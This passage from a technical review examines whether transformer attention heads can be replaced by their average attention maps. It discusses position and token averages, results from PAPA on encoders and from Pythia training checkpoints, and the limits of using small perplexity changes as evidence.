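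The mask could supply the missing information through the overlap between running averages. The same overlap causes the recency bias that Kim and colleagues derived. If a first-layer head averages all the value vectors so far, and these are independent with mean zero, the cosine between its outputs at positions $j$ and $i$, with $j < i$, is $\sqrt{j/i}$ on average. For position 100, the cosine is 0.995 with position 99, 0.71 with position 50 and 0.5 with position 25. A later head that compares these averages would favour nearby tokens in any text, but the comparison alone would not pick out exactly the previous token.

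Splitting by means would file this signal under content. The running average at position 100 is a different vector in each text, and over many texts those vectors average to zero, so the position means contain nothing. In general, the mean score for a pair of positions is

$$\overline{q_i \cdot k_j} = \bar q_i \cdot \bar k_j + \overline{(q_i - \bar q_i)\cdot(k_j - \bar k_j)},$$

where the bars are averages over texts. In the first layer, the last term is close to zero if the tokens at $i$ and $j$ are unrelated. In later layers, the query and the key both contain traces of the same earlier tokens, so the last term can depend on distance even when the means don't. The cosine curve in *TriAttention* leaves out this term too, which may be another reason why it predicts many heads only moderately well.

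To include it, we can average the scores for each pair of positions after subtracting each row's mean to remove constants. The result contains every dependence on position that survives averaging, whether it comes from the embeddings, the rotations or the mask. But we can no longer compute the kernel from the weights and a few mean vectors, and a layout shared by the texts can again be mistaken for a positional preference.

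## Replacing attention with its average to test whether the rest matters

Kernels, averaged maps and variability scores describe where a head attends, but not whether the model's predictions would change if the head attended elsewhere. That also depends on the value vectors, which differ in length, and on later layers, which may make little use of what the head adds.

For example, suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to an attention sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to a noun whose value vector has length 2. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.08, and the noun contributes one of length 0.40, which is five times as long even though the noun has a quarter of the sink's weight.

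### Influence by position

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured influence instead of weights. They used layer conductance, which divides the score of the next token among the positions in a layer:

$$C_\ell(s) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{\ell,s}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

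Here $f$ is the score, $h_{\ell,s}$ is the hidden state at position $s$ in layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ scales the input from all zeros to the actual text. The first factor is how sensitive the score is to that hidden state, and the second is how much the hidden state changes with $\alpha$.

They moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so every word they counted appeared once at each position. Averaging over words then gives a profile by position that doesn't depend on which words tend to open a sentence. They did this for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B.

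The last two positions had 0.3 to 0.4 of the influence in the early layers and nearly all of it in the final layer, compared with 0.2 under an even split. The first two positions exceeded 0.25 only in early layers of Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, and their share shrank with depth. By contrast, the first token alone receives 57% of all attention in GPT-2 small. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 57% covers every destination and the conductance covers only the prediction after the last word. Still, an attention sink with a value vector close to zero would produce this mismatch.

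The growing concentration on recent positions is partly built into the architecture. After the final layer, the model computes the next-token score from the last hidden state alone, so the hidden states at all other positions have zero influence at that point, even in an untrained model. But the last hidden state also contains any information that attention has brought from earlier words, so a late-layer profile that peaks at the end doesn't show that the model ignores the beginning.

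The profiles for eight texts and a scrambled one had correlations above 0.99, and Rahimi and colleagues conclude that they reflect the model and not the input. That holds for the averages, but each profile pools hundreds of words, so influence could still vary a lot from one window to the next. In most layers, words such as "the" and "of" had more of their influence at recent positions than nouns and verbs did. To find out whether such departures from an average matter, we have to remove them and see whether the model performs worse.

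### The replacement procedure

Constant-attention replacement does this for attention weights:

1. Average each head's map over a set of calibration texts.
2. Choose the heads to replace.
3. Run the model on other texts, using the averaged map in place of the weights those heads would compute, and leave everything else alone.
4. Measure the change in prediction loss or in the score on a task.
5. Repeat with cruder substitutes, such as equal weights or no output at all, to see what the averaged map adds.

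The replacement keeps the current text's value vectors, so it changes the output at destination $i$ by

$$\sum_{j \le i} \left(\bar A_{ij} - A_{ij}\right) v_j.$$

The length of this vector is at most the total variation distance between the row and its average, multiplied by the largest distance between any two value vectors in the row. Low attention variability therefore guarantees a small change to the output, but the change can also be small when variability is high. For example, a head that switches between two full stops with similar value vectors could have high variability, yet replacing its attention with the average would barely change its output.

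The average is also the best fixed map in one precise sense. As Li and colleagues show, for any fixed map $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A - P\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|A - \bar A\|^2 + \|P - \bar A\|^2,$$

where the squared lengths sum over all entries. The second term is zero only if $P$ is the average, and the first is the head's variance, which no fixed map can reduce. This is a statement about weights, so they also tested its relevance to predictions by replacing single heads in their small language model. Over 118 heads, variance had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the increase in loss. It was still 0.54 after they controlled for the layer and for how widely each head spread its attention. Variance is a useful guide to the damage, but far from a complete one.

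### What encoders lose

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, applied the procedure to whole pretrained models. They tested the base and large versions of three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on six tasks. Their method, PAPA, freezes each model and replaces some or all of its attention maps with averages over the task's training texts. They then trained a small classifier on the resulting vectors. They also moved the separator tokens to fixed positions, because averaging would otherwise have blurred the pattern of any head that attends to them.

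Replacing every map lowered scores by 8% on average relative to the original model. Replacing half of them usually made little difference and sometimes helped. To choose that half, Hassid and colleagues first trained a weight for each head that mixed its own map with the averaged one. They then replaced the maps of the heads that gave their own maps the least weight.

The RoBERTa-base tests also included maps that use no data. One gives the most weight to the current token and less to others as distance grows, following the harmonic series. Another sets all weights to zero, which removes the heads' output. The last column below gives the share of attention's contribution that the averaged maps keep, calculated as their gain over no attention divided by the original model's gain over no attention.

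| Task | Original | Averaged maps | Distance decay | No attention | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Named entities (NER) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech (POS) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 100% |

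The scores have only two decimals, so the shares for paraphrase and parts of speech are rough. Even so, the last column changes the interpretation of the 8%. On inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the relative loss is only 12%, but a model with no attention still gets 0.66. The averaged maps therefore keep just a quarter of what attention added on inference, compared with nearly all of it on named entities.

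The paper also states that no drop exceeded 20%. This must refer to points on the scale, because the grammaticality score fell by 34%, from 0.47 to 0.31.

Distance decay explains little of what the averaged maps preserve. On grammaticality, replacing attention with distance decay works no better than removing attention. On named entities, it recovers somewhat more than half of attention's contribution, presumably because neighbouring words help to identify a name. About 90% of the averaged maps had a diagonal pattern, but attending exactly one token back is different from attention that fades symmetrically with distance. About 40% of heads put most of their weight on the special tokens that open the input or separate its parts, which a decay curve can't reproduce.

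The comparison is somewhat unfair to decay, which uses a single generic curve, while averaging gives every head its own map. When Hassid and colleagues let training adjust the decay matrices along with the classifier, the named-entity score rose only to 0.78 and the grammaticality score stayed at 0.08. The rest of the model was frozen and had learned to work with particular heads, so an unfamiliar pattern may have disrupted it even if that pattern would be useful in a new model.

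Li and colleagues gave each head its own curve. They approximated the averaged map as

$$\hat P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_j + \rho_{i-j}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{\alpha_l + \rho_{i-l}}},$$

with one number $\alpha_j$ for each source position and one number $\rho_{i-j}$ for each offset. This form can represent a sink, a previous-token head or any decay curve. It fitted 118 of their 144 heads to within 0.2 nats per row, measured by KL divergence. For most heads in that model, then, the fixed part of attention is close to a preference for certain positions combined with a preference for certain offsets.

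### Why better models lost more

Among the six encoders, those with higher original scores lost a larger percentage when Hassid and colleagues replaced all their attention maps with averages. Six models is a small sample, and a model that starts further above the no-attention level can lose more. But the two RoBERTa models support the trend. The base version originally averaged 0.81 over the six tasks and the large version 0.83, while both scored 0.75 with averaged maps. The larger model's advantage apparently relied on attention that varied with the input.

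The models' performance fell more on masked-word prediction, the task of filling in hidden words. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rose by 1 to 1.5 from about 2, which multiplies perplexity by between 2.7 and 4.5. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the drop may be larger because the models were trained on this task and became too specialised in it to tolerate a change, not because the task needs more attention.

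To test this, they used ELECTRA, a similar encoder trained to spot replaced words rather than predict hidden ones. Its log perplexity rose by only 0.44. That fits their explanation, but ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting hidden words, with a starting log perplexity of 3.51. If predicting a hidden word does require input-dependent attention, a model that never learned to do it well would also lose less. A stronger test would compare models that start from the same score.

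### Training with fixed attention from the start

Replacing attention with its average shows what a trained model relies on. Earlier studies asked separately whether a model could have learned to work without input-dependent attention. The translation models with seven hand-written heads per encoder layer were one such test. Adler and colleagues recount that You and colleagues (2020) replaced learned self-attention in translation models with fixed bell curves with little loss in performance, and that Tay and colleagues (2021) found even random fixed matrices competitive.

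Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, tested fixed attention maps in language models of about 500 million parameters. In two versions, the queries and keys came from one fixed input, either random vectors or a stretch of web text, so the maps were the same for every text the model read. Both kept over 92% of the standard model's average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks, but guessing already scores about 40% on these tasks. If the standard model scored 50%, for instance, a model with 92% of that accuracy would score 46% and keep only 60% of the standard model's margin over guessing.

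Results were better when Xue and colleagues alternated simplified layers with standard ones. These mixed models often matched or beat a fully standard model. Removing all exchange of information between tokens reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. A model seems to need some of this exchange, and the exchange seems to need to depend on the text in some layers but not all.

### Averaging by token instead of position

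An averaged map treats everything that depends on the words as noise. Adler and colleagues average over pairs of tokens instead of pairs of positions. For each head, $W_{st}$ is the mean weight that a destination with token $s$ gives to token $t$, over the texts in which $t$ is available. To predict the head's output in a particular text, they keep only the tokens that are present and rescale:

$$\hat A_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}, \qquad \hat z = \sum_t \hat A_{st}\,\mu_t.$$

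Here $\mu_t$ is the average value vector of token $t$ over the corpus, and the formulas assume that no token occurs twice. The paper calls $W$ a mean-field kernel, a term from physics for replacing many individual interactions with an average one. The deviation from this kernel is $D = 1 - \cos(z, \hat z)$, where $z$ is the head's actual output. $D$ is 0 if $z$ and $\hat z$ point the same way.

Suppose a head always gives 0.9 of its weight to the one full stop among eight sources and divides the rest equally. The full stop is equally likely to be in any position. The averaged map is then 0.125 everywhere and the variability is 0.775, so the head looks uniform on average and noisy in individual texts. Averaging by token instead gives 0.9 for the full stop and 0.014 for any other token, which reproduces the head's weights exactly in every text.

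| Head | Replaced by its average over positions | Replaced by its average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to the previous token | No change | Loses the exact position |
| Attends to full stops | Spreads over all positions | No change |
| Induction head, varying gaps | Loses its target | Loses its target |

The token average fails for a previous-token head because it ignores word order. Each token gets a weight that reflects how often it directly precedes $s$ in the corpus, whether or not it does so in this text. Both averages fail for an induction head, because its target depends on what came earlier in the text.

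The two replacements also differ in how much they remove. Hassid and colleagues kept the current text's value vectors, while Adler and colleagues substitute corpus averages for those as well. The gap between actual and predicted output therefore has two parts:

$$z - \hat z = \sum_t (A_{st} - \hat A_{st})\,v_t + \sum_t \hat A_{st}\,(v_t - \mu_t).$$

The first part comes from unusual attention and the second from value vectors that reflect the surrounding text. On ordinary text in GPT-2, the average deviation was 0.29, of which 0.18 came from attention and 0.11, more than a third, came from the values.

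### When attention stops matching its average

Adler and colleagues made this substitution at 19 points in the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They replaced the output of every head at every position where the destination token was among the 1,000 most common, which was 65% of positions.

For roughly the first 100 training steps, the substitution changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, while the models' normal loss fell by more than three nats. The gap began to widen after step 128 and grew sharply through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in these models. This happened after the same amount of training text in all three models, although the largest is 75 times the size of the smallest. The more limited checkpoints of another model family, OLMo 2, suggest similar timing.

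An average could replace the heads' attention early in training because the heads were still close to the uniform causal baseline. At the start, a head's attention varied by a factor of only about 1.5 between tokens, compared with more than 20 by the end of training, and the kernel hardly changed before step 128. The early improvement came from other parts of the network.

The cause of the gap is less certain. Adler and colleagues connect it to in-context learning, a model's use of patterns in the current text, and they have good evidence for this link in single heads. In the smallest model, a head's deviation and its induction score were uncorrelated up to step 256, but the correlation was 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 as induction heads formed. However, the token average discards word order, so previous-token heads would open a gap too. The gap also began to widen well before the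 induction window. Repeating the experiment with averages over positions would help distinguish the two explanations, because previous-token heads would keep working after that replacement and induction heads would not.

Li and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale. At several points in training, they replaced the lowest-variance quarter of heads with positional averages. This immediately raised perplexity by 2.7% after a quarter of training and by 8.0% at the end, so even the lowest-variance heads became harder to replace as training went on.

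At the end of training, the larger Pythia models had lower losses than the smaller ones, but their losses were similar when attention was replaced with its average, which removes the context-specific part. The same was true of the two RoBERTa models.

Adler and colleagues also compared different kinds of prompts in fully trained models. The table shows how much the loss on the last prediction rose, in nats, when they replaced attention with its token average and when they shuffled the context.

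| Prompt | GPT-2, replaced | GPT-2, shuffled | Gemma 2 2B, replaced | Gemma 2 2B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens that repeat | 9.19 | 7.09 | 14.01 | 5.03 |
| Five examples of a task, then a new case | 9.90 | 5.86 | 18.02 | 6.33 |
| Ordinary text | 2.36 | 2.53 | 2.36 | 2.72 |
| Random tokens without repeats | −0.82 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.21 |

The first two kinds of prompt can only be solved from the context, and the replacement ruins performance on them. On random tokens without repeats, the context doesn't help prediction, and GPT-2 predicted slightly better with its attention replaced. The paper calls the replacement harmless in this case, but it raised Gemma's loss by 2.00 nats, nearly as much as on ordinary text. Shuffling raised the loss by only 0.21 nats, so the increase can't come from missing useful information about word order. Some of it probably comes from the replacement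 pushing later layers into states that rarely occur.

### Ranking heads by deviation

To rank the 144 heads of GPT-2, Adler and colleagues changed the order of the calculation so that averaging came first. For each token $s$, they averaged the head's actual outputs over all texts and did the same for the predicted outputs. They then removed the mean over tokens and compared directions.

The top 20 heads include three induction heads and five heads that other researchers had already identified as copying names from earlier in a text. But five of the top seven heads carry information about absolute position. A high deviation therefore shows that a token average misses something, but that can be position, so it is not evidence that a head responds to content.

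Four previous-token heads rank near the bottom, which seems to conflict with their failure under the token average, but the order of averaging explains this. In a single text, the kernel gives the wrong weights for such a head. Over all texts, these errors cancel because the head's average output after "sat" is the average over the words that come before "sat", and the kernel contains those words' frequencies. Heads near the bottom may therefore be impossible to replace with a token average in any single text, even though their average output matches it.

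The induction heads are therefore near the top of the list, while the previous-token heads that supply them are near the bottom. Adler and colleagues suggest that this pattern is general, with an early head applying one rule at every position and a later head using the result selectively. Removing the early head would disable the later one, so the ranking doesn't measure importance.

### How much a small loss can tell us

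If replacing a head's attention with its average barely raises perplexity, other heads may be compensating. In the model of Li and colleagues, replacing one low-variance head raised perplexity by an average of 0.058%. If these increases simply added up, replacing 36 heads would raise it by about 2%, but replacing 36 together raised it by 5.1%. Single-head tests can therefore badly underestimate what a group of heads does.

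Perplexity also rises less if the model trains further after the replacement. Fixing a quarter of the heads halfway through training left perplexity only 0.66% higher at the end, whereas doing so in the finished model raised it by 8.2%. The 8.2% reflects what the finished model relied on, much of which a model can learn to do without if it keeps training. After further training, the exact pattern hardly mattered. Perplexity rose by about 0.77% when the heads had random fixed preferences for positions and offsets, and by 0.81% when the same heads were removed entirely. A small increase after further training is therefore weak evidence that the averaged map captured what the heads had been doing.

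Some tasks can't show how much a model loses when its attention is replaced. RoBERTa-base with no attention still scored 0.80 on paraphrases, against 0.85 with it. Li and colleagues' small models answered 27% of the questions correctly on a four-choice reading test, where guessing would get 25%, so we can learn almost nothing from their score of 26% after replacement. The loss can also vary widely between tasks. When Li and colleagues fixed 30% of the heads in Qwen3-4B without retraining, accuracy fell by 1.3 points on questions about everyday physical reasoning but by 11.3 points on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

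A large loss may come from shortening the head's output rather than from losing its choice of vector. If a head normally picks one of eight unrelated value vectors of length 1, their average has a length of only about 0.35, and later layers may fail because their input is so much shorter than usual. Comparing the result with other replacements, or allowing a little retraining, helps to separate these causes.

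Rare behaviour is the hardest to detect because the loss is averaged over all tokens. A 0.66% rise in perplexity is an increase of 0.0066 nats per token. When Adler and colleagues replaced GPT-2's attention, its loss on a repeated sequence rose by 9.19 nats. If a replacement raised the loss by that much on one token in 1,400 and left the others unchanged, perplexity would also rise by 0.66%. A head that acts only on acronyms or repeated names could stop working without noticeably changing the average loss. Detecting this requires prompts that trigger the behaviour.

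Average loss can also understate how well a model with fixed heads does on a particular task. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues fixed a quarter of the heads in a fully trained model and then continued training, which left perplexity 1.5% higher than in a standard model trained for the same time. They then trained both models to retrieve the partner of a given token from eight pairs in a sequence. With 64 pairs, the model with fixed heads answered 54% of queries correctly and the standard model 26%. The advantage wasn't consistent when they fixed the heads only after a model had learned the task, so it seems to depend on how the other heads adapt.
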